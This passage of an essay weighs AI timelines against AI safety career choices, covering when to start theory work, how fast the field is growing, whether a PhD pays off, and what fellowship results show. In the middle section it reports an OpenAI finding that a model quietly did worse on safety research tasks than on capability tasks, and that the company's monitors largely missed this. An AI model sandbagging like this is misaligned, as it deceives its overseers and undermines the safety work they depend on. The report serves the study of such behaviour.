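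Nearsightedness is a good reason to put off any research that depends on the details of AI in the late 2030s, though it is no longer a reason to put off testing current models, since researchers can already see both the models and the danger. In early 2017 there were no large language models or transformers, the design that underlies them. A researcher writing safety tests then for the models of 2026 would have had to guess almost everything about them, and a researcher writing tests today for the models of 2036 is in a similar position.

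Another effect that favours an early start is *course setting*, which means finding out that people are heading in the wrong direction. If a theoretical approach has a fatal flaw, it is better to discover it before 50 people have built their careers on the approach. A small group can often do this without taking many people away from urgent work.

Ord uses the term *self-improvement* for training and other lasting gains in ability. A person who trains earlier has more years to use the skill, and a four-year course that starts in 2029 can't have graduates before 2033.

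Field building loses the most from a late start because its growth compounds. Suppose a new branch of alignment theory starts with ten people and grows by 21% a year. After ten years it has 67 people, who have done about 300 person-years of work between them. If it starts three years later, it has only 38 people by then and has done about 147 person-years of work, so a 30% shorter run halves the work. Ord warned that this kind of growth slows once the people who are easiest to reach have joined. After that, a late start loses only the missing years of work, but a field can take a long time to reach that point. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, has taken 17 years to pass 10,000 members since Ord and MacAskill launched it in 2009.

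Someone founding a new branch of theory also has to do some of the theory early, even if their main purpose is to recruit. One reader replied to Ord in 2014 that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk, and that concrete work can teach things that no amount of planning would. Ord had already allowed for some early research on these grounds.

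Engineering is the clearest case of work that can wait. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a post from early 2025, compares it to space travel. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025, because engines will have improved. AI was reducing coding time so quickly that the author suggested assuming it would halve every year. The author judged half of the papers they had worked on in 2024 to be badly timed. One measured attacks on models that were already out of date, and the same study would have taken less work and been more relevant in 2026.

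Unlike a space probe, which keeps the engine it launched with, a research team can adopt faster tools partway through a project. Suppose a project needs four years of coding at today's speed, and the speed doubles every year. A team that starts now and adopts each new tool will finish in about 1.9 years. A team that waits two years will need only nine months of work, but it will finish ten months later than the first team. Waiting reduces the labour but delays the result, so it suits projects whose results nobody needs soon.

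### Ten years that hiring cannot shorten

The remaining effect in Ord's essay is *serial depth*, the need to do some work in sequence, and it matters most for theory. Suppose a theory programme has ten steps, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before, while a testing project has 40 separate tasks that each take one person a year. The table shows when they would finish.

| | Four people, starting at the end of 2026 | Four people, starting at the end of 2029 | Forty people, starting at the end of 2029 |
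|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: ten steps in order | End of 2036 | End of 2039 | End of 2039 |
| Testing: 40 separate tasks | End of 2036 | End of 2039 | End of 2030 |

A funder who waits three years to start the testing project can more than make up for the delay by hiring. On the theory programme, extra people could try other approaches at the same time, which would raise the chance that one of them works, but none would be ready sooner. Even if a bigger team could cut a fifth off every step, a programme that started three years late would finish at the end of 2037, a year after one that started now.

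The three-year delay matters if AI arrives between the end of 2036 and the end of 2039. A straight line through Ord's published forecasts suggests that the early programme has about a 56% chance of finishing in time and the late one about a 45% chance, so waiting reduces the programme's expected value by about a fifth. Someone who could do very good urgent work in those three years might reasonably accept that loss, but a theorist with little to offer on current models has no reason to wait.

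People disagree about whether alignment contains any ten-year chains of this kind. *A note about differential technological development*, a 2022 post, argues that it does. In its simplified example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 form four strands that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it helps people finish the other 900. The post predicts that studies of how current models behave will split up easily, but that theory will be slow because a field often has to train a new generation before anyone sees what was wrong with the old concepts. It gives general relativity as an example of work that needed years of one person's concentrated thought.

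One commenter objected that the examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up greatly in wartime when governments assign more people to it. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Another commenter thought a rough craft of alignment might be good enough for AI of about human ability, which could then help with what comes next. If so, the serial research may not be needed before transformative AI arrives.

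Serial depth was also the part of the 2014 essay that Ord was least sure of. The business examples Ord knew suggested that a head start of a couple of years was enough. Nobody has measured how long the chains in alignment theory are, and the figure of 25 years is an illustrative assumption. The case for starting theory early is therefore weaker than the case for starting to build a field, where the harm from delay follows from ordinary growth.

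### What Forethought's estimates imply

MacAskill and Taylor's note for Forethought compares three dates by which AI research might be fully automated. If it happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading US companies to do it first, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI in place. By 2035, governments and businesses would have had a decade to get used to AI, though China might be ahead. By 2045, China and the US would be equally likely to lead. The safety community would understand the problem much better by then but might have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

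They conclude that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most leverage if AI is two to ten years away. Within that range, direct work has the most leverage if AI arrives early, and funding if it arrives later. Efforts to improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing an AI-enabled coup, probably have the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away. The note appeared in January 2026, so the early end of the two-to-ten-year range is now about a year away.

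The 30% to 50% premium that they put on a 2035 future without a takeover comes from four probabilities, which Taylor and MacAskill each guessed for each date: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, puts people with good enough values in charge, and avoids failures of reflection or bargaining afterwards. Multiplying them gave Taylor 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, a ratio of 1.29. MacAskill was much more pessimistic, with 0.044 and 0.068, but the ratio was similar at 1.54. (Taylor's published figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16 and not the 0.14 in the note, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 should be about 1.75 on those figures instead of 1.93.)

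An experienced researcher can use these ratios as a test. Suppose the researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 0.020 percentage points if AI research is automated in 2027, and by 0.014 points if it is automated in 2035. The first figure is 1.43 times the second, which passes Taylor's test but fails MacAskill's. A newcomer who could lower the risk by 0.001 points in the 2027 case and 0.010 in the 2035 case fails both tests, and should prepare for 2027 only if automation is at least 13 to 15 times as likely then as in 2035.

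MacAskill and Taylor don't put much trust in the ratios. They call several of the inputs guesses whose reasoning they can't fully explain. Before doing the exercise, they expected the future to look best if AI came late, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same one on another day, could have made the early scenario look best. Their main point is that the calculation should include the value of the future. Large changes to the ratios wouldn't change the newcomer's answer, but they would change the answer for an experienced researcher whose choice was already close.

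Views about how dangerous AI is can also be a reason to focus on either short or long timelines. Delaney points out that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will probably expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AI, which is a reason to work on short timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect the world to survive only if AI comes late, and so may want to work on long timelines, where there is still a chance.

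### How fast the field is growing

One more person will matter less later if many more people are working on safety by then. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from estimates of 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical staff had grown by 21% a year. Another version of the count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts non-technical growth at about 30% a year, but this is at best a rough average because it comes from a straight line, whose percentage growth rate isn't constant.

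One critic said the count covers people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and misses many others, especially academics. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff were relevant to transformative AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another.

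Forethought uses a wider range of 10% to 25% annual growth for the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI safety. According to a footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, this range is based on Todd's estimate that the community's membership grew by 10% to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and on growth of 24% a year in committed money, excluding the collapsed crypto exchange FTX.

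Cotton-Barratt's formula turns these rates into estimates of leverage. The table shows how much more work people will have done by the end of 2035 than by the end of 2027, assuming growth has been steady and continues. The last column divides the result by Forethought's ratios, since a future saved in 2035 may be worth more than one saved in 2027.

| Yearly growth | Total work by 2035 ÷ total work by 2027 | Leverage of one unit of work in 2027 ÷ in 2035 |
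|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| 21% | 4.6 | 3.0 to 3.6 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 3.9 to 4.6 |

*Timelines to what?* reaches a threefold multiplier by a different route, and the middle row is close to it. A multiplier of that size gives experienced people a strong reason to work on early AI. But in every row, a newcomer who will be ten times as productive in 2035 still has more leverage then.

These figures also treat safety research as a single pool. Only about 12 of the 620 current staff on the technical list come under theoretical research or agent foundations, the study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Other categories include some theorists, but theory is clearly a very small part of the total. If most newcomers go into testing and interpretability, the field could be four times as large by 2035 and still have few people working on theory. Scarcity would then be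 a reason to work on theory, even though for the field as a whole it is a reason to prepare for AI arriving early.

### Whether AI will do the slow research itself

The ten-year estimate for the theory programme assumed human researchers. Suppose instead that by the end of 2029 AI can do in a month what takes people a year, even in theoretical work. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would have seven years of work left, which AI would finish in seven months. A programme that began at the end of 2029 would take AI ten months. Three years of human effort would therefore bring the finish forward by three months, which would matter only if transformative AI arrived in those three months.

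The evidence that AI can take over research has become much stronger this year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

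AI has also done theoretical work of the kind that people expected to be slow, so it is now hard to argue that theory must take decades simply because it is deep. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. In Anthropic's, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent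 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

Very large numbers of AIs doing research would still face some of the limits that human researchers do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more computers allow more runs but don't make each run shorter. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI copies can share code and results without years of training, so replacing people with AI could bring a large one-off gain in coordination. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied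 the net effect.

OpenAI has reported a more direct reason for caution. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

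The drop went along with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors. Work on the foundations of alignment may not raise the same doubts. But while the graders could measure the shortfall in code, people might not notice for years if a model put less than its best effort into a theory that nobody else understood. A plan to leave safety theory to AI therefore needs a way to tell good work from bad.

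It is becoming less certain that humans will keep choosing the research questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on experimental research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, and found that the systems were improving rapidly. When the researchers put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, better taste alone kept progress accelerating in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. That result depends on an assumption about the parts of taste they did not measure.

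A computer can check every step of a proof, which is why the autumn's mathematics was so convincing, but it can't check whether a theorem's definition of "safe" covers what people care about. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly long before Claude worked on it, but alignment researchers have no agreed statement of what they need to prove. If they ask an AI to supply one, they can't simply trust its answer, because the AI's reliability is part of what they are trying to establish.

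*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for starting some slow research now for a different reason, that unfinished agendas can be handed to AI. It applies this argument more to agent foundations and decision theory than to interpretability, which may be useful soon anyway. A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines still make such research perhaps ten times less useful. The research also takes time away from work on current models and policy, and a mistaken agenda could lead AI researchers to build on bad ideas.

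Both points are reasonable, and they suggest a narrower task than writing the whole theory. A few people could work out what a solution would have to show, test those criteria on small cases and record the approaches that failed. This would take much less work than a full team would do in ten years, and it would be useful whether people or AI systems did the rest. But the people who later judge the answers will need years of training. If they begin only when AI starts producing theories, they may still be learning when companies have to decide whether to rely on those theories.

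## What years of training cost a student if AI may arrive first

A student who starts a PhD next autumn will probably finish between 2030 and 2034. On the faster forecasts, transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive first. If it does, the student will have given up several years of possible work for training they never used. Shorter courses carry the same risk on a smaller scale. The PhD is a good test case because it is long and people in AI safety have argued about it for years.

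### How much better the training has to make someone

Suppose a student can either start useful work now or train for *d* years and produce nothing until the training ends. Suppose also that transformative AI has a constant hazard rate *h*, so the chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Work counts only if the student does it before AI arrives.

If the student starts now and does one unit of good a year, adding up the chance that each future year's work will count gives an expected total of 1/*h*. If the student trains first and then does *m* units a year, the adding up starts at year *d*, and the total is *m* × e^(−*hd*)/*h*. The two plans are equal when:

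*m* = e^(*hd*)

For five years of training to be worthwhile, a graduate's work must be at least *m* times as valuable per year as the work they could have started immediately. If the median wait for AI is ten years, a hazard of about 7% a year, *m* is 1.4. If the median wait is three years, a hazard of about 21% a year, *m* is 3.2.

As the field grows, a year of work will probably also be worth less in 2032 than in 2027. If its value falls at a rate *g*, this reduces the value of later work just as the hazard does, so *h* + *g* replaces *h*. With *g* at 0.15, a fall of about 14% a year, the multiples rise to 3.0 and 6.7. For a student who expects a ten-year wait, the growth of the field then reduces the value of later work more than the chance that AI comes early does.

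PhD students usually produce some research while they train. If a student produces a fraction *f* of what they would have produced in a job, they give up only the rest, and the rule becomes:

*m* = (1 − *f*) × e^((*h* + *g*)*d*) + *f*

| Median wait for AI | No decline, no output while training | *g* = 0.15, no output while training | *g* = 0.15, half of normal output while training |
|---|---|---|---|
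| 2 years | 5.7 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 3.2 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The fraction *f* depends on what the student would otherwise do. A talented programmer with an offer from a company's safety team might produce a third as much at a university. Someone rejected by every safety organisation might produce more at a university than anywhere else, and so would lose no output by training.

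Some of the rule's assumptions favor training, and others favor starting work now. The rule understates the value of starting now by assuming that a person who does so never gets better at the job. If that person's output doubles after two years, the graduate must produce 4.9 times the newcomer's first-year output, instead of 3.0 times, with a ten-year median, and 9.9 times, instead of 6.7, with a three-year median.

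The rule also treats work done after AI arrives as worthless, which biases it against the PhD. If such work keeps a fifth of its value, the multiple for a three-year median falls from 6.7 to 3.6. For a ten-year median, it falls only from 3.0 to 2.7, because the student would probably graduate before AI arrives.

The constant hazard rate is the least realistic assumption, because most forecasts have a long tail of late dates. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will arrive in the next five years, equally likely at any time, and a 50% chance that it won't arrive during a 40-year career. The median wait is five years, so the table gives a multiple of 2.0 with no decline and no output. The correct figure is 1.2, because nearly all the student's potentially useful years come from the case where AI doesn't arrive during the career. With *g* at 0.15, the correct figure is 2.8,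 compared with 4.2 in the table. A student whose forecast is split between early and late arrival like this will get a more accurate figure by using the whole distribution instead of the median.

### Five-year projects on different forecasts

Ord made a simpler version of this calculation when deciding whether to write another book. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on risks to humanity's survival, he thought there was no time for a second one. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting planning, getting a publishing deal, writing, waiting for the publisher and at least a year for readers to respond. Ord put the chance of AI arriving in that time at one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. It needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as a project that has its effect immediately.

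The same step gives very different results on other 2026 forecasts. Kokotajlo's March forecast has a median of 2030 and a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033. The five-year mark falls between those dates, so the chance of arrival by then is between 50% and 63%.

| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value a five-year project keeps | How much more valuable it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
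| Forecasting Research Institute experts | under 20% | over 80% | under 1.25 times |
| Ord, March | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Kokotajlo, March | 50% to 63% | 37% to 50% | 2.0 to 2.7 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | at least 35% to 65% | at most 35% to 65% | at least 1.5 to 2.9 times |

The November row gives a lower limit on what the student loses. It includes only the chance of arrival before 2028, and some of the remaining probability must fall between the start of 2028 and the end of 2031.

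Ord lists a PhD among the projects that take years to produce results, but a PhD student gives up five years of work that would have started counting at once, whereas someone writing a book gives up another project. If we join Ord's published forecasts with straight lines and assume a 40-year career, the PhD has to multiply the student's yearly output by about 1.3 to be worthwhile, or by about 2.7 if the value of work also falls at a rate of 0.15. The reassuring figure of 80% holds for the risk of being too late, but a student who applies it to a career leaves out most of what they would give up.

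Another mistake is to treat AI arriving "within ten years" as AI arriving in year ten. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan say that becoming a research lead takes about five years. They think this looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better with a ten-year timeframe, because about five years would remain to contribute. That holds only if AI arrives in year ten. If it arrives sooner, the student would have less time to contribute, and possibly none.

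| What the student believes | Chance that AI arrives before graduation | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in exactly ten years | 0% | 2.0 |
| AI will certainly arrive within ten years, and any time is equally likely | 50% | 4.0 |
| AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years, at a constant hazard rate | 29% | 1.4 |

These figures leave out the decline in value and any output during training. Treating the median as the arrival date can also make a PhD look worse than it is. A student with a median of ten years who plans as if AI will arrive in year ten will require too large a benefit from the training, because half the probability lies later.

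One defender of PhDs replied that the training might triple the quality of someone's research, so doing research for half the time could be better. Tripled quality would make up for the lost time in the first and last rows, but not in the middle one. Nobody has measured whether the typical gain is anywhere near that large.

### The case for a PhD and the case against

Gleave, who founded the alignment research organisation FAR.AI and whose opinions the post mostly reflects, is making a claim about *research leads*, who originate and judge research directions, whereas research contributors carry out other people's. Gleave and colleagues say that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles. Someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team.

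They argue that future research leads benefit from a mentor's feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell immediately whether it is promising. A student who brings a mentor an idea every week can therefore get about 26 judgements, and the reasoning behind them, in the time it takes to test one idea. Gleave recommends learning to predict the opinions of many good researchers, and thinks a student who ends up disagreeing with their advisor is making progress. A PhD also comes with three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. At companies, leaders often set the agenda, and independent researchers rarely find a mentor who can spare even an hour every other week.

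For such a student, *m* in the break-even rule is an average over graduates who become research leads and graduates who don't. Suppose a research lead does ten times as much good a year as the student could do in a job now, and other graduates do 1.5 times as much. If one graduate in five becomes a lead, *m* is 3.2. By the table's figures for a student who produces nothing while training, that is just enough with a ten-year median and less than half of what a three-year median requires. If half become leads, *m* is 5.75, which is enough with a three-year median only if the student produces about 17% of normal output during the PhD. The estimate should also subtract the chance of becoming a lead without the degree from the chance with it.

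There is little evidence on whether a PhD improves a student's chance of becoming a research lead. Gleave and colleagues observe that most research leads at industry laboratories seem to have PhDs. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a researcher who began an AI safety PhD in Germany and left it, points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Two people can't show how common this is. The prevalence of PhDs among leads is also weak evidence that the degree helps, because universities admit students who already look promising and until recently there were few other ways into the field. A fair test would compare similar people who did and didn't do a PhD, and neither source does this.

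*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also complains mainly about feedback. The author describes projects that run for months or years before anyone knows whether they worked, and perhaps one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the student's area. A newcomer at a company or non-profit usually sees their manager more often and has a team to learn from. The author grants that a PhD gives people the freedom to have ideas, watch them fail and develop better judgement, and that mentor quality matters most wherever someone works. Gleave would agree, but they differ over how often a student can expect to find a good mentor. An applicant can investigate this for a particular laboratory by talking to its current and former students.

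Critics of Gleave's advice raised the worse possibility that many PhDs teach people to reason badly and to write to sound clever. Defenders replied that even a mediocre advisor's students learn to compare their method with a sensible baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report the uncertainty. They said that safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring often lacks these practices. If both sides are right, a bad PhD could raise a student's technical standards but make them worse at choosing questions, the skill a research lead most needs. Gleave himself warns that a PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety.

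A PhD can also make the student miserable. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes long stretches of lonely work, reviewers who reject papers for poor reasons, and competitors who publish the same result first. Gleave accepts that graduate students' mental health is notoriously poor, though he suspects that independent researchers may fare as badly. A miserable student will produce less during the PhD and after it, which lowers both *f* and *m*.

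### Whether fit matters more than the forecast

Some career advisers argue that the decision to do a PhD hardly depends on timelines. The value of a particular PhD can vary several-fold depending on how well it suits the person, students do real research during the degree, and forecasts are too unreliable to settle a close decision. Some careers also require a PhD, so a student can't start them sooner by skipping it.

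The break-even figures support this argument only when timelines are long. For a student who produces half of normal output, moving the median from 20 years to ten raises the multiple from 1.8 to 2.0, and almost any difference in fit would outweigh that increase. But moving it from ten years to two raises the multiple from 2.0 to 6.5, and few students can expect a PhD to make them more than six times as productive, however well it suits them. The exceptions are students who would do nearly as much safety research at university as in a job. With *f* at 0.9, the multiple for a two-year median is only 2.1.

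One critic of the original advice agreed that fit matters but thought that fewer people should still do PhDs if timelines are shorter, because shorter timelines raise the standard of fit that justifies one. The figures support this view. A student should be able to name the advisor, the likely research and the reason that research would go better in the PhD than in a job.

### Leaving early

PhDs take three to seven years depending on the country, and longer ones require a much higher multiple. With a ten-year median, *g* at 0.15 and no output, the required multiple is 1.9 for a three-year PhD and 4.6 for a seven-year one. With a three-year median, the multiples rise to 3.1 and 14.

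*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* treats this lock-in as a reason to prefer direct work, at least for people who mainly want skills or credibility. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* replies that students can leave if a better opportunity appears. Its advice is for people who have finished a short safety research programme and have no firm plans. Applying takes them a few days to a few weeks and costs around $80 per application. They don't have to decide whether to start until the following autumn, and by then they may have found a job or changed their minds about AI. The post warns that leaving a PhD can upset an advisor and may harm the safety community.

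*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is by a former student who left their program. Before starting, they had committed to reconsidering the PhD later and leaving if it wasn't working. They think many more students should leave, and that people stay partly because quitting feels like failure.

A student who is willing to leave can apply the break-even rule to one year at a time. With *g* at 0.15 and half of normal output during training, another year is worth it if it raises all later output by at least 12% with a ten-year median, or 23% with a three-year median. The first year with a good mentor might easily meet that threshold, while a fifth year spent turning finished papers into a thesis might not. The rule works less well for students who need the degree itself, such as future professors, or would benefit from having it, such as many applicants to government agencies. For them, leaving after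 four years of a five-year PhD may be worth much less than four-fifths of finishing it.

Todd uses a similar one-year test. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so even a person with a five-year horizon should train. Strictly, it takes five years of work after the training year. Someone with exactly five years in total would do 4.8 years' worth of work by training first and 5 by starting at once. With a constant hazard and no decline in the value of work, the training is worthwhile if the median wait for AI is longer than 3.8 years. With *g* at 0.15, the median has to be longer than about 21 years.

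Todd's example therefore fails for most people once they allow for the growth of the field, but he chose 20% as a modest figure. He mentions retraining in machine learning and moving into policy, which people can often do within a year and may help far more. A year could easily double the output of someone with almost no relevant skills, which would pass the test at every median in the table.

Todd also thinks people should ask in which years their own impact will peak, rather than when AGI will arrive, and treat the time until then as their planning horizon. For someone focused on AI, he expects those years to fall just before and after AGI. If the transition is slow, important work could remain 10 or 15 years later. He suggests that everyone plan over at least five to ten years, even people who expect AGI in three. Skills and exploration still matter over that period, though less than they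 would in a 40-year career.

Work done after AI arrives may be more valuable in some fields than in others. A lawyer who trains for three years and then helps write the rules for a world full of AI workers may do their best work after AI arrives. Someone training to find flaws in language models has less reason to expect that, because AI may by then find the flaws better than they can.

### How quickly newcomers contribute

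The break-even rule compares training with starting work now, so the comparison makes sense only if an untrained person can do something useful. Commenters on Kidd's post had only a few examples of this, but research fellowships have since produced more evidence.

The fellowship at Anthropic lasts four months and doesn't require a PhD, earlier papers or machine learning experience. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time to work on safety. In one project, fellows found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model built on the same base developed the same preference after training on those lists. An earlier fellow developed a way to block whole classes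 of new attacks on a model's safeguards after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of its protections for deployed models.

So some people do useful short-timeline work within months. But Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose among them and shape them. The programme shows that a newcomer can quickly carry out an experienced researcher's idea, which is the contributor's job in Gleave's terms. It offers little evidence on how fast people learn to come up with such ideas themselves.

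Most people who go through MATS lack a doctorate. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of survey respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 77% of the scholars they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference within a year, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team in that time and 16% could found a new safety organisation. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that three-quarters of the scholars who stayed on after the main programme published something, counting forum posts and code, and about 43% had work accepted at a conference. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety.

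A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, gives some idea of how long publication takes. The table pools its published results by cohort.

| Most recent cohort | People who answered | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.1 | 53 | 74% | 36% |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

The most likely explanation for the gap is that the newest cohorts had less time to publish. The true rates in both rows are probably lower, because successful alumni were more likely to answer. Even so, only about a third of the older group reported a paper at a top conference, which makes the mentors' 77% look generous, although the mentors were judging what a different group of people could do. The alumni most often credited the programme with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CV (30) and giving them professional connections (24). A short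 programme therefore helps people partly by letting them show employers an ability they already had.

These results come from people who passed a very selective process. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort, so an average applicant had about a one-in-18 chance. A fellowship is an alternative to a PhD only once a student has an offer. Applying to both takes little effort, and the student then learns which options they have.

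MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested education level, coding scores and other features in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. No feature was a consistently strong predictor of how mentors rated the fellows, and all of them together explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in ratings. This may suggest that doctoral training doesn't make a large difference to alignment research, since fellows with more education might otherwise be expected to do better. In an overview of the same research, MATS (2026) names publication record as the most consistent signal and recommends giving the coding test less weight, because it predicted who got in but not how well they did.

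This is weak evidence that having done research matters more than holding a degree, and it can't settle the dispute about PhDs. The samples are small and include only people who were admitted, so they don't show how those people differ from the ones who weren't. The mentors' ratings also mostly reflected one overall impression. A twelve-week project is a poor test of whether somebody could lead a research agenda for ten years.

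For a student who wants to be a contributor, the fellowships are good evidence against spending five years on a PhD first. A student who wants to be a research lead can use a fellowship as a trial. In three or four months, they learn whether they like research, and they may also get the paper and reference letters that a good PhD programme expects.

### What AI tools do to the value of training

We have little direct evidence on whether AI tools shorten research training or make it obsolete, and these outcomes would push the student's decision in opposite directions. If better tools cut a five-year training to three years, the break-even multiple would fall from 3.0 to 1.9 with a ten-year median timeline, and from 6.7 to 3.1 with a three-year median. If AI instead learns to do the work the student is training for before transformative AI arrives, the calculation should use that earlier date,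 and the multiple would rise.

*Do You Really Need a Cryptography PhD in the AI Era?* (2026) takes the pessimistic view that a research direction that looks important at enrolment may be irrelevant or solved by graduation, and suggests spending the five years on public code and competitions instead. This is one blogger's opinion about a field where employers care a good deal about finished code. The warning also applies more to a student's topic than to their skills. A student whose thesis problem is solved by AI in the third year loses a result and perhaps some papers, but still has three years of practice at judging ideas.

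It would be worse for the student if AI overtook that judgement. Gleave's case for a PhD depends on that skill remaining scarce, and the *TasteVal* results suggest that it may not. Gleave's argument about mentors also assumes that experiments are slow. If AI agents can finish a six-month project in one month, a student who works alone will get six results in the time one used to take, and weekly meetings with a mentor will provide about four opinions per result instead of 26. Gleave and colleagues already say that lacking a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage in fields with fast feedback, such as the study of how models work internally.

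AI could also make the alternative to a PhD worse. Todd told 80,000 Hours that many organisations may soon employ fewer junior staff and more managers, each overseeing many AI agents. Contributor jobs would then be harder to get, and people who could direct research would be more valuable as long as AI could not do it too. A student who expects this should try to reach the independent part of a PhD early. Gleave suggests spending the first year or two learning to carry out projects, often other people's, then moving to one's own ideas. If AI does much of the coding, the first stage can probably be shorter.

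### Longer training and slower problems

Whether a student should train for longer is a separate question from whether they should research long-timeline problems. A doctoral student can spend five years testing current models and publish findings that companies use each year. Someone without a degree can start long-timeline work on alignment theory now. A student who graduates in 2032 can start short-timeline work on the problems with that year's models.

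Training for longer makes sense if the student will improve quickly and has a good place to do it, while choosing a slow problem makes sense if work on it has to start now, whether or not the researcher needs more training. For a student who does both, the delays add up. With a ten-year median, a student who does a five-year PhD and then a five-year project has a 50% chance of finishing before AI arrives, compared with 71% for a graduate who can start the project immediately. With a three-year median, the chances are 10% and 31%.

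The topic also affects how much useful work a student gives up during training. A student who tests released models might produce half as much as a company researcher, while a student of foundational theory might produce nothing usable before graduating, which raises the multiple the theorist needs. But few people are entering theory, so the value of a theorist's work may fall more slowly. If it falls at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the theorist with no output needs a multiple of 1.8 with a ten-year median, and the tester needs 2.0. With a three-year median, the theorist needs 4.1 and the tester 3.9. On these guesses, the choice of topic makes little difference to whether a PhD is worthwhile.

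A student who tests models can learn from the results, but a flawed theoretical idea may look sound for years unless someone more experienced notices the problem. Students drawn to theory therefore benefit more from a good advisor than students who work on current models do, and an advisor who knows little about the subject does them more harm.

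## How tenure changes the research that academics choose

A professor can stay in a university post for 30 years or more, which makes it look like a good place for long-timeline work. But in the United States, the university usually decides after about six years whether a new professor can stay.

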